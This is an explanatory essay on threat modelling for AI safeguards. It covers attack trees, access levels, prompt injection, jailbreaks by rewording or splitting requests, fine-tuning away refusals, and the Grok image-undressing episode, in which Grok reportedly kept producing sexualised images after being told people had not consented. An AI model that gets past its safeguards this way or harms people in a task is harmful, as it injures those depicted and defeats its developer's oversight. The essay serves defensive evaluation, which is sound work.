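# Threat modelling: judging AI developers' safeguards against realistic adversaries

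## What a threat model is and how it tests a safeguard

A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary wants, knows, can reach and can spend. An adversary, or threat actor, is a person or group trying to use or damage a system against its developer's intent. Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers use it to decide which defences are worth having. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, face the same decision about their safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model for purposes such as breaking into computer networks or building a weapon. Many documents call these measures "mitigations".

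A safeguard is only strong or weak against a particular attacker. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that the word "security" means nothing until one has asked "Secure from whom?" and for how long. A refusal that stops a curious teenager may not slow down a criminal gang. If a developer reports only that "the model refuses harmful requests", nobody can check the claim, because it doesn't specify which attackers the model should withstand or for how long.

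### The parts of a threat model

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) reduces a threat model to the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. "Capabilities" covers several things that vary independently, so the table splits them up for two examples, a bicycle locked outside a station and a chat service whose developer has promised that it will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers.

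| Part | The bicycle | The chat service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thing protected | The bicycle | The hospital's patients and records, which the developer protects by denying an intruder its model's help |
| Adversary's goal | To sell the bicycle, or just to ride home | To lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom |
| Skill | Can pick a lock, or can only cut one | Can tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one, or cannot |
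| Knowledge of the defence | Knows that this brand of lock has a weak hinge | Knows that a filter scans each answer before the user sees it |
| Access | Can reach the rack from the street, or needs a key to a shed | Has a chat window, or has a copy of the model |
| Money | The price of a power tool | The price of one subscription, or of fifty |
| Time | Two minutes until a guard walks past | One afternoon, or six months of evenings |

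Changing a single entry in a threat model, such as the attacker's goal, can change whether a defence works. A bicycle lock is enough against a thief who only wants to get home, because he will take the next bicycle instead, but not against one who wants that particular racing bicycle and will come back with a power tool.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards agency, asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile describes the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and how much the model could help with each task. Separating the tasks matters because a model usually helps with only some of them. A chat service, for example, has little to do with how an extortionist collects the ransom. NIST also notes that one capability can call for several profiles. A criminal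 organisation and a state would use automatic discovery of software flaws in different ways, so a safeguard may be adequate against one and not the other.

### Where the method comes from

In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The one now called Kerckhoffs' principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy steals the system, because its security rests on a key that users can change. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws from this the wider rule that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

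For a chat service, the principle means judging a filter as though the adversary had read its description. This is close to what happens, since researchers have repeatedly got chat models to print the hidden instructions that operators write for them. Rescorla cites advice from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that operators should not treat those instructions as secret or rely on them for security. The analogy with ciphers fails in one respect, because a model trained to refuse has no key. Changing a cipher's key restores its secrecy almost at once, but when somebody finds a wording that gets past a model's training and posts it online, the developer has to retrain the model or build another filter.

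A century after Kerckhoffs, Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described an attacker on a computer network who can obtain any message that passes and who is also "a legitimate user of the network". Their opening example shows what the legitimate account is good for:

1. Alice sends Bob a message that only Bob can decrypt. Bob's side is meant to acknowledge it by sending the same message back, encrypted for whoever appears as the sender.
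2. The attacker intercepts Alice's message and forwards it to Bob under his own name.
3. Bob's side follows the rules and returns the message, encrypted for the attacker, who reads it.

The attacker has used the service as any customer could, without breaking the encryption. Most people who misuse a chat service are in the same position. Dolev and Yao then repair the scheme by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text, and they prove that the repaired version withstands anything their attacker can do. Adding one more layer of encryption makes it breakable again. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of a defence, and a developer who lists five safeguards has not yet shown that the five together are stronger than two.

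Dolev and Yao judged protocols by the worst case, calling one insecure even if the attack depended on Alice starting a conversation, which she might never do. They could still prove some protocols secure because their threat model assumed that the attacker could not break the encryption itself or alter the public list of keys. Language models allow no similar assumptions because, as Rescorla explains, even the designers cannot reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, including one very similar to its training material. Evaluators therefore have to judge a chat service's safeguards by trying to break them, rather than by proving them secure.

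Schneier's attack trees put the adversary's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. In his example, an attacker can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting into the safe, learning the combination, or installing the safe badly so that it opens easily later. These alternatives form an OR node, which costs as much as its cheapest branch. When several steps must all succeed, they form an AND node, which costs the sum of its branches. To overhear the combination, for example, the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud.

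A single safeguard can raise the cost of an attack only to that of the next cheapest route. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person better, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because for that amount the attacker can hire people to threaten that person instead.

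In the same year, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft drew up STRIDE, a checklist meant to keep engineers from overlooking any of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that one was not given). Most of these apply easily to a chat service. For example, signing up with a false identity is spoofing, and a leak of other people's conversations is information disclosure. The central worry about AI misuse is harder to classify. A paying customer who asks for harmful help and gets it hasn't forged anything or broken into anything, and the service has answered a request as it normally does. Elevation of privilege is probably the closest category, but an engineer who worked only from the list could easily miss the case, which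 is a reason to start from the adversary's goal.

### An attack tree for a chat service

Here is a small tree for the hospital example. The figures, invented to show the arithmetic, are days of work for one moderately skilled criminal.

```
GOAL: get working AI help with breaking into
      a hospital's computers                          10

  A. Get it from the service despite refusals
     (all three steps)                                20
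       - keep an account open                          1
       - get past the model's training to refuse       4
       - get past the filter that scans answers       15

  B. Get it as a trusted user (either one)            10
       - pass as a licensed security tester           10
       - take over a real tester's account            12

  C. Get it in harmless-looking pieces (both steps)   30
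       - ask for the pieces separately                 5
       - fit them together unaided                    25

  D. Go around the service (either one)               14
       - adapt a model that anyone can download       14
       - steal the service's own model             1,000
```

The criminal chooses route B, which takes 10 days. Suppose the developer spends a year improving its filter, so that getting past it takes 60 days instead of 15. Route A now takes 65 days, but the criminal can still reach the goal in 10 by route B. Stricter checks on who counts as a licensed tester might lengthen that step to 40 days, but the criminal would then reach the goal in 12 by taking over a tester's account. Once the developer has protected those accounts as well, the criminal needs 14 days by route D. Safeguards on the service can't increase that time, because they don't affect a model that the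 criminal runs at home.

Improving the filter gave no extra protection against this criminal. Suppose the attacker is instead a teenager with a subscription who will not forge a licence or steal an account, cannot adapt a model, and would not know how to fit the pieces together. Only route A is left, and the better filter raises the time it takes from 20 days to 65, so the same improvement is now useful. Schneier points out more generally that the attacker's characteristics decide which parts of the tree a defender has to worry about. For example, organised criminals will risk prison, but bored graduate students mostly will not.

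The figures in an attack tree are estimates, and nothing in the tree shows when a branch is missing. Schneier recommends handing the tree to another person and repeating the process, for months if necessary. The time an attack takes can also fall without warning. If one attacker spends 20 days on route A and publishes the method, the next person may need an hour. NIST therefore asks testers to consider what information about getting round a safeguard may become public, and how quickly the developer could fix the flaw.

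### Misusers, hijackers and thieves

The tree has a dishonest user at its root. Two other adversaries want different things from the same service, and safeguards that work against one of the three often do nothing to stop the others.

**The user who misuses the model** has or obtains an account and wants help that the developer means to withhold. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The victims are outsiders, such as the hospital's patients. Developers use refusal training, filters and account bans against this kind of user.

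**The third party who attacks an honest user** may have no account. He plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, a technique called prompt injection. In Rescorla's example, the user's AI assistant summarises an email from the attacker, and the email causes it to send him the user's other emails. Checking the user's identity does not help, because she is who she claims to be and asked for nothing wrong. Rescorla says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, for example by restricting which actions the assistant can take.

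**The thief** wants the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. The main defence is ordinary computer security, which means controlling access and watching for large transfers of data. NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, where someone breaks into a system, from unauthorised use, where someone with a legitimate account uses it for a forbidden purpose.

Adversarial distillation falls on both sides of that line. A customer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers, which is theft of a sort, carried out through an ordinary account. It is hard to detect because the traffic is small compared with everyone else's. Rescorla compares the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Moonshot AI with the 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025.

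### Levels of access

Of all the parts of a threat model, access does the most to determine which safeguards still function.

An adversary with the lowest level of access can only type into a chat window and read the replies. He cannot see the model's workings or the filters around it. Security researchers call this black-box access. At this level, the developer can scan both the requests and the replies, log the conversation, slow the user down, and close the account.

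An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests directly. The customer still can't see the model's internals, but a program can try thousands of variations overnight, where a person typing would try dozens. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Fine-tuning lets an adversary change the model's behaviour as well as his questions. An adversary may also be able to see some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it might have written. This is often called grey-box access, and it falls between black-box access and full access.

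The adversary with the most access holds the model's weights. He may have stolen them, but usually he doesn't need to, because many developers publish theirs. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security institute, defines an open model as one whose weights anyone can download, run, fine-tune or inspect, and a closed model as one that people can reach only through an API or a chat product. An adversary who holds the weights can leave out the developer's filters, and the developer has no account to close and no log to read. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which is stored in the weights, and Rescorla reports that people can remove it from current models with little loss of ability. The developer also cannot recall a published model, so the model has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

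NIST applies this ladder to red-teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs play the adversary. It says testers should consider each level of access that a threat actor might have and find the lowest one at which the red team reaches its goal. Learning that a safeguard fails once the attacker can fine-tune the model is more useful than learning only that it fails, because the developer can decide who may fine-tune. Outside testers need deep access for this work, and each grant of access creates another point from which a thief could operate. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for weighing that access against its risks.

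### From a rule for users to a requirement on safeguards

A developer's usage policy is a list of rules for users. A five-step procedure in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins by rewriting those rules. (The institute, a government body, published them before February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute.) Its own example starts from the statement that users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyber attacks. This becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from being *able* to use it for them. The institute adds that it is valuable to state which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it is assuming. For the hospital case, the rewriting goes like this:

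- **Rule:** Users may not use the model to break into computer systems.
- **Requirement:** Safeguards must prevent users from using the model to break into computer systems.
- **Requirement with an actor:** Safeguards must prevent a person with no training in hacking, a chat subscription, $500 and three months from getting working help with breaking into a hospital's computers.

If someone breaks the rule, the user is at fault and the rule still stands, whereas if someone gets the help, the developer has failed to meet a requirement it took on. Naming the actor makes the requirement attainable. Rescorla holds that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical, and if he is right, no service can meet a requirement that covers all users. The danger is that a developer picks a weak adversary and passes its own test, but outsiders can at least see that choice and object to it, which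 the bare rule does not allow.

The remaining four steps follow from the requirement.

One step is to describe the safeguards, which the institute sorts into three classes. *System safeguards*, such as refusal training and filters, keep an adversary who has access to the service from getting harmful behaviour out of it. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks and bans, keep the adversary from reaching the service at all. *Maintenance safeguards*, such as a routine for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, keep the other two classes effective over time. On the tree above, system safeguards make routes A and C harder, access safeguards make it harder to take route B or keep an account open, and maintenance safeguards keep these things from becoming easier again. The institute's document doesn't cover protection against model theft, so part of route D falls outside all three classes. A model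 downloaded from another developer also falls outside them.

The institute asks developers to gather evidence that their safeguards suffice. It lists red-teaming of single safeguards or of all of them together, static tests (sets of attacks that do not change in response to the defence), and automated attacks by AI. It wants third parties to collect this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

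NIST gives more specific conditions for a red team to represent the adversary fairly. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The developer should compare the team's expertise, money and time with those of the threat actor and make up any shortfall, for example by giving the team more access or splitting the task into easier pieces. If the team works on a harmless substitute task, that task must be at least as easy as causing the real harm. A team that fails at an easier task would probably fail at the real one too, but the same can't be inferred from failure at a harder task. NIST also acknowledges that developers may be unable to match a real adversary's time and niche expertise, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

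New jailbreaks appear, so safeguard test results from the day of release go out of date. The institute recommends retesting regularly and improving the methods as the field advances.

To decide whether the safeguards are enough, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that they meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

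### The test

A reader can test any safeguard from its description by naming the actor, listing the moves open to that actor, and asking whether the safeguard still works against each one. For example, the safeguard might be a filter that scans a chat service's answers, and the actor a small extortion gang with ordinary subscriptions, a few hundred dollars and a month to work with.

- The gang can lie about who they are and why they are asking. The filter probably survives this, provided that it judges the answer and ignores the story that came with the question.
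- They can reword the request and try again, several hundred times. Nobody can settle this one from a description; it takes an experiment.
- They can open new accounts when the developer closes the old ones. The filter covers every account, so it is still in place, but the gang gets more attempts.
- They can ask for the help in pieces. A filter that looks at one answer at a time fails here, because each answer is harmless.
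- They can give up on the service and download another model, where there is no filter.

A sentence in the terms of service that forbids hacking fails at the first of these moves.

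## Safeguards that work only if the user is honest

Lying is the easiest thing for the extortion gang to do, and some safeguards so obviously fail against it that an evaluator can identify them without running an experiment. She writes down what must be true of the user for the safeguard to work, then asks whether the adversary would make it true. For example, the clause that forbids hacking works only if the gang obeys it, which the gang has no reason to do.

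Checking whether a safeguard relies on the user's honesty settles only some cases. If the safeguard works only under a condition that the adversary controls and would rather not meet, it fails against that adversary. If the adversary doesn't control the condition, for example that a filter recognises a dangerous answer, the safeguard passes this check but still has to be tested against attacks.

Average refusal rates can hide this problem. Suppose a chat service will explain how much of a certain drug is fatal, but only to users who say they are nurses, and 5 in every 100 people who ask say so. The service then refuses 95% of these requests, yet it never refuses anyone who types "I am a nurse". The relevant refusal rate for a dishonest user is zero in this case, because it should be measured after he has told the most favourable story he can easily tell.

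### Robots.txt and the evil bit

Website owners have used a safeguard of this kind since 1994, when Martijn Koster defined the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The owner puts a text file called robots.txt on the site, listing the pages that crawlers (programs that visit web pages automatically, such as those used by search engines) should leave alone. In the later formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". A crawler also chooses the name that determines which rules apply to it. The standard also warns that listing a page in the file reveals its location to everyone, so an owner who wants to keep a page private should require a login.

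In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how well robots.txt requests work. They followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days on 36 websites run by Duke University. On one busy site, they installed three increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter, as one would expect if operators comply only while it barely inconveniences them. Some kinds of bot, including the crawlers behind AI search, rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent violations by well-behaved bots probably came from other bots using their names. Operators with something to hide have good reason not to identify their scrapers, so figures for self-declared bots probably overstate compliance among scrapers as a whole.

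Robots.txt does affect operators who have decided to cooperate. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller study of seven AI bots. Six came from operators who had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

The "evil bit" is an extreme example of the same idea. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), published as an April Fools' joke, proposed a use for the one spare bit in the header of every packet of internet data. Attackers would set the bit to 1 and everyone else would leave it at 0. Firewalls would drop every packet marked 1 and would have to let through every packet marked 0. The check would be fast, need little computation and make no errors, provided that attackers cooperated. In the section on security considerations, Bellovin notes that everything will "depend critically on the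 evil bit being set properly".

"The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header", a 2003 April Fools' proposal, requires attackers who build their packets by hand to set an "evil bit" marking those packets as malicious. The joke is useful for reading AI developers' documents because some real safeguards also rely on information that only the attacker can supply, and accept it as true.

### Policies, birth dates, professions and labels

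Usage policies are the most common safeguard of this kind. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, published on xAI's website, forbids jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Anyone attempting a jailbreak has already decided to get help that the developer means to withhold, so a rule against it is unlikely to stop them. The policy can still change the behaviour of users who didn't know that something was forbidden.

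Asking users to declare their age keeps children out only if they enter their real birth date. The teenagers who most want access have the strongest motive to lie, and they can do so simply by entering an earlier year. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered xAI's chatbot Grok on its website, on the social network X and in its mobile app, which Apple's App Store rates as suitable from age 13. The assessment rated the overall risk "unacceptable", partly because of poor age verification.

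A stated profession or purpose has the same weakness when the user's word is the only evidence for it. xAI's (2025) risk framework made an exception for users "whom we know to be using those capabilities for benign or beneficial purposes". Whether that exception passes the honesty test depends on how xAI knows the users' purposes. If it has signed a contract with a laboratory and checked who works there, an outsider can't qualify just by lying in the chat, though this kind of verification can fail in other ways.

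Generated pictures and videos are mainly labelled with provenance metadata, which is a record of how the file was made that is stored alongside the picture, or with a watermark, which is a signal worked into the picture itself. Metadata informs the next viewer only if everyone who handles the file leaves it in place, and the people with most reason to deceive have most reason to remove it. The same SpaceXSI policy forbids users to strip either kind of label, but that rule also depends on users being honest. How well a watermark resists removal has to be tested by experiment. Either label is informative when present, but its absence doesn't show that a picture is real.

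The table applies the test to four types of user. The careless user means no harm and hasn't read the rules. The teenager is under age but claims not to be. The determined novice has no expertise but is willing to spend months trying, and the organised group has money, skills and several accounts. The last row covers a model whose developer has told it to refuse when the user's bad intent is clear. The entries are judgements based only on the descriptions.

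| Safeguard | What must be true of the user | Careless user | Teenager lying about age | Determined novice | Organised group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Knows the rules and keeps them | Works once he learns the rule | Fails on the age rule, may work on others | Fails | Fails |
| Self-declared age | Gives a true birth date | Works if he is under age | Fails | Does not apply to an adult | Does not apply to adults |
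| Stated profession or purpose | Tells the truth about it | Works, since he has no reason to lie | Fails if a lie would help | Fails | Fails |
| Removable media label | Leaves the label on | Usually works | Fails if he wants to fool someone | Fails | Fails |
| Refusal on clear intent | Reveals what he intends | Works when he blurts it out | Works until he rewords | Fails after some rewording | Fails |

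Several safeguards fail against the teenager even though he has no technical skill. He differs from the careless user only in wanting something he would be refused if he told the truth. Willingness to lie predicts who gets past these safeguards better than expertise does.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

Millions of real requests to Grok tested safeguards of this kind in the winter of 2025–26. Anyone on X can tag Grok's account under a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture as a public reply. Around the end of December, large numbers of users began asking it to undress the people in photographs. According to Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, the trend began with adult-content creators who asked for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users then asked for the same kind of pictures of women who had not consented,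 and of children.

A few weeks earlier, the GitHub user pre63 had posted *Safety Instructions*, a copy of what appear to be the standing instructions for Grok 4. These tell the model to refuse queries that show "clear intent" to engage in any of a list of activities, which includes making sexual material involving children. Otherwise it should "assume good intent", and the instructions give the example that the words "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is under age. They also warn that users may forge the model's own earlier messages, hide requests in code or claim to have switched off the rules. Whoever wrote them expected users to lie about the rules but still presumed that they were honest about their purposes.

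The copy is unofficial, but its central phrase matches the public framework that xAI (2026) adopted that June, which describes declining requests that show "clear intent" as its "most basic safeguard" against malicious use. However, the copied text belongs to the Grok 4 chatbot and doesn't establish which instructions governed the image tool on X. It is evidence of how xAI approached misuse, but it doesn't prove what caused the flood of images.

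*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. The *New York Times* reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

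The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65%, or just over 3 million, were sexualised. Its count included men and children, and it classed pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, and mistakes in judging age from a picture would widen it. AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, found that 2% of all the images it examined, sexualised or not, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

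X first responded by threatening users, in a reply from Musk to a post arguing that the person holding a writing tool decides what it writes. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that X's safety account then announced that it would treat people who got Grok to produce illegal material as though they had uploaded it themselves. X would remove the material, permanently suspend the users and, where necessary, notify the authorities. DiResta and Szóka's *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026) reports that X did suspend some users, notably over pictures that were, or came close to, child sexual abuse material.

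Judged by the honesty test, such a threat can do little by itself. It deters only users who know that the picture is illegal, expect X to find them and care about losing their account. It doesn't cover pictures that are degrading but lawful where the user lives. It also takes effect only after Grok has published the picture and the woman in it has received the notification.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply but left subscribers free to make the same requests. About a week later, roughly two weeks after the trouble started, X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. This rule applied regardless of who was asking or why. DiResta and Szóka contrast the delay with Google's response when its Gemini model produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis. Google switched the feature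 off until it had a fix.

Reporters then tested which requests still worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account largely ignored requests for bikinis but produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that Grok's app and website still generated sexual images in private. Reuters found that the flood of public images had subsided, but that the Grok chatbot still made sexualised pictures on request, even after reporters warned it that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

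These testers had described the harm openly, so a presumption of good faith does not explain why the model helped them, as it could have if they had concealed their purpose. Ashley St. Clair, who sued over pictures of herself, gave a similar account in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. She says that Grok confirmed in a reply that she did not consent, said it would stop, and then generated more explicit pictures. If she and the reporters are right, the system failed even when people were honest with it, and better detection of hidden intent would not have been enough to fix it.

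Governments treated the matter as a failure by the company as well as by its users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and French ministers reported some of the content to prosecutors, according to an earlier Reuters report. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. It says its task is to judge whether a site has taken appropriate steps to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If it believes a company has failed, it issues a provisional decision and hears the company's response before making a final decision. X could not meet this standard by showing that its rules forbade the pictures, because the standard concerns what X did to protect people.

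### The context a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in March 2024 that some misuse would get past even a model that followed its safety training perfectly. Their main example in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument runs as follows:

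1. The email itself is ordinary. It might say that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached.
2. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page, which the criminal never shows to the model.
3. The model therefore receives the same request from the criminal as from an office manager with a real deadline.
4. Any rule that refuses the criminal must also refuse the manager, so a model can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

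The criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, because he asks for something the model is supposed to provide. The essay extends the argument to disinformation, where someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. It also applies the argument to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology. The essay played down that danger too, arguing that information about creating pathogens was already easy to find. That part depends on how capable models are, and the essay is two and a half years old. xAI now accepts that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier for people seeking such weapons. The point about missing context applies to more capable models as well, since they still can't inspect an attachment that nobody has shown them.

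Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has consented. A developer can still refuse to generate any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. X's second restriction in January was a tradeoff of this kind. It also blocked performers who wanted pictures of themselves, which X evidently considered acceptable.

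*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to *AI safety is not a model property*, objects to ruling out safeguards inside the model altogether. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because the original also says that training models to refuse is not useless. The practical question is how much of the harm is visible in the request. Someone who wants the person in a photograph undressed has to ask for exactly that, but someone who wants a phishing email can ask for an email without mentioning phishing.

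An evaluator can test any safeguard that infers intent from a conversation by keeping the request the same and changing only the story around it. If a request for a fatal dose fails when the user sounds angry but succeeds when he says he is writing a novel, the safeguard is responding to the story, which an adversary can make up. xAI's framework says its models should decline requests that show clear intent, which depends on what the user reveals. It also lists classifiers, programs that check for safety whenever a query touches on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. A novelist and a poisoner who ask for the same synthesis would both set off a classifier that responds to the topic. An attacker may be able to disguise the topic as well, but he would then have to get a useful answer to the disguised question, and only an experiment can show how hard that is.

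Sometimes a person outside the conversation can supply the missing fact. DiResta and Szóka explain that companies have to rely on reports to know that an intimate picture of an adult is non-consensual, and that X belongs to StopNCII, a scheme for such reports. A person submits an intimate image of herself, the scheme turns it into a unique number, and the participating companies agree to block that image from being shared or modified by AI. The victim supplies the fact about consent, so the safeguard doesn't need the abuser to be truthful. But she has to know which picture to submit, and nobody would have thought to register an ordinary holiday photograph before a stranger asked Grok to undress the person in it.

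Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as the email scanners that already check for phishing. This differs from Musk's view that responsibility lies with the user, although their comparison of a model nobody can misuse to a computer nobody can use for bad things sounds close to it. In the Grok case, that place was X, which belonged to the same company as the model, so xAI could have acted on either the model or the platform.

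### The case for presuming good faith

A developer who treated every user like the organised group would have a nearly useless product. People ask about poisons because they have small children, and staff trainers write fake phishing emails to teach colleagues what to look for. AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent, which is a fair point in the copied Grok instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor call a model that misjudges such cases "an overzealous censor" and expect it to miss real misuse too.

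The trade can be written as a rough rule. Let *p* be the share of people making a certain request who mean harm, *H* the average harm that a refusal prevents for each of them, and *B* the average benefit that a refusal takes away from each honest person. Refusing everyone does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

As an invented example, if one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a phisher, and the email is worth a dollar to each of the other users, then refusing them all is justified only if it prevents about $10,000 of harm per phisher. It probably prevents much less, because a phisher can write the email himself. When the request is to undress a photograph of a stranger, a large share of requesters are malicious, the benefit to the others is small and the harm to the person pictured is serious, so refusing everyone is easy to justify.

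The rule also shows why a refusal is worth less than it seems if a lie can defeat it. *H* includes only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the determined novice rewords his question and gets the answer, the refusal has prevented nothing in his case, while the honest user who gave up after one attempt has still lost the benefit. Such a refusal is justified only if it prevents enough harm from careless and impulsive users to outweigh that loss.

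Whether most users are honest depends on the feature and the time, and a developer can check it. Most people asking for help writing emails probably are. The same assumption was a poor guide to image editing on X in the first week of January, when between two-fifths and two-thirds of Grok's pictures were sexualised. Some were not abusive, because users had asked for pictures of themselves, but a company watching its own output could have seen within a day or two that it could no longer assume most users of the feature were honest.

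A published policy is useful even if it doesn't stop anyone, because it gives a company the stated ground it needs to close an account. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some adversaries. They also expect misuse to be much easier to recognise afterwards than when a request is made, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account and may have the finished attack to show what they were for. They added in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring worked. Monitoring's value against the organised group also depends on how easily the group can open another account.

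### Which claims these safeguards can support

A developer can reasonably claim that a clear policy and a model that declines openly harmful requests will reduce accidental and impulsive misuse. It can test this by comparing how often people produce forbidden material before and after it changes the policy or the model. It can also claim that its rules give it grounds to remove people, provided that it keeps logs and acts on them. If it checks age only by asking for a birth date, it can claim only that it keeps out children who answer truthfully.

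Safeguards that rely on the user's honesty don't support a statement that users are *unable* to get harmful help, which is how the UK AI Security Institute recommends wording safeguard requirements. Adding more of these safeguards doesn't help much. If the barriers are a box to tick, a birth date, a stated profession and a stated purpose, a determined novice can get past all four with about a minute of typing.

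A developer who wants to claim more has to identify a safeguard that works the same way whether or not the user is lying, and name the adversary it is meant to stop.

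## Whom developers say they are defending against

Developers that name an adversary usually do so in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. It quotes each policy's descriptions of attackers who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The paper is a master's project from Tsinghua University, but its survey consists almost entirely of quotations that readers can check against the policies.

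Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gives the most concrete profile. Its 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing power and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test from that description, and a critic could ask how many people with an undergraduate's skills have $1 million to spend. Microsoft doesn't explain what low skill means in its "low-skilled actor", so critics can't challenge that profile in the same way.

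The table shows how seven other developers compare with Magic in Zhang's survey.

| Developer and date of policy | CBRN attacker | Cyber attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | Undergraduate-level skill, three months, $1 million of computing |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not a subject expert | A person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
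| G42, February 2025 | A person with introductory biology, or "even a determined actor" | "Even a determined actor" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium skill (for example, a STEM education) or expert (PhD level) | Low skill, low-to-medium skill, or "well-resourced and expert" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups with high skill | No attacker, only work that would take expert teams a month or more |
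| Cohere and Nvidia, February 2025 | None | None |

Naver, the Korean internet company, doesn't describe an attacker either. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that release their models' weights, are missing from the survey because they have published almost nothing of this kind. Zhang points out that these companies are the most exposed after release, since they can't recall their models.

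Several companies promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and Microsoft wants testers to allow for the resources real actors would have. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise unless the company specifies in its policy which attacker it has in mind.

How a developer describes its adversaries can influence how strongly it protects a model. Google DeepMind, for example, argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have low or medium resources, and so are unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights as a cybercrime syndicate might. If that is right, the developer can justify weaker protection against theft for this risk. The argument has a gap, because a syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and then the people with fewer resources would have them too.

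### Changes since April 2026

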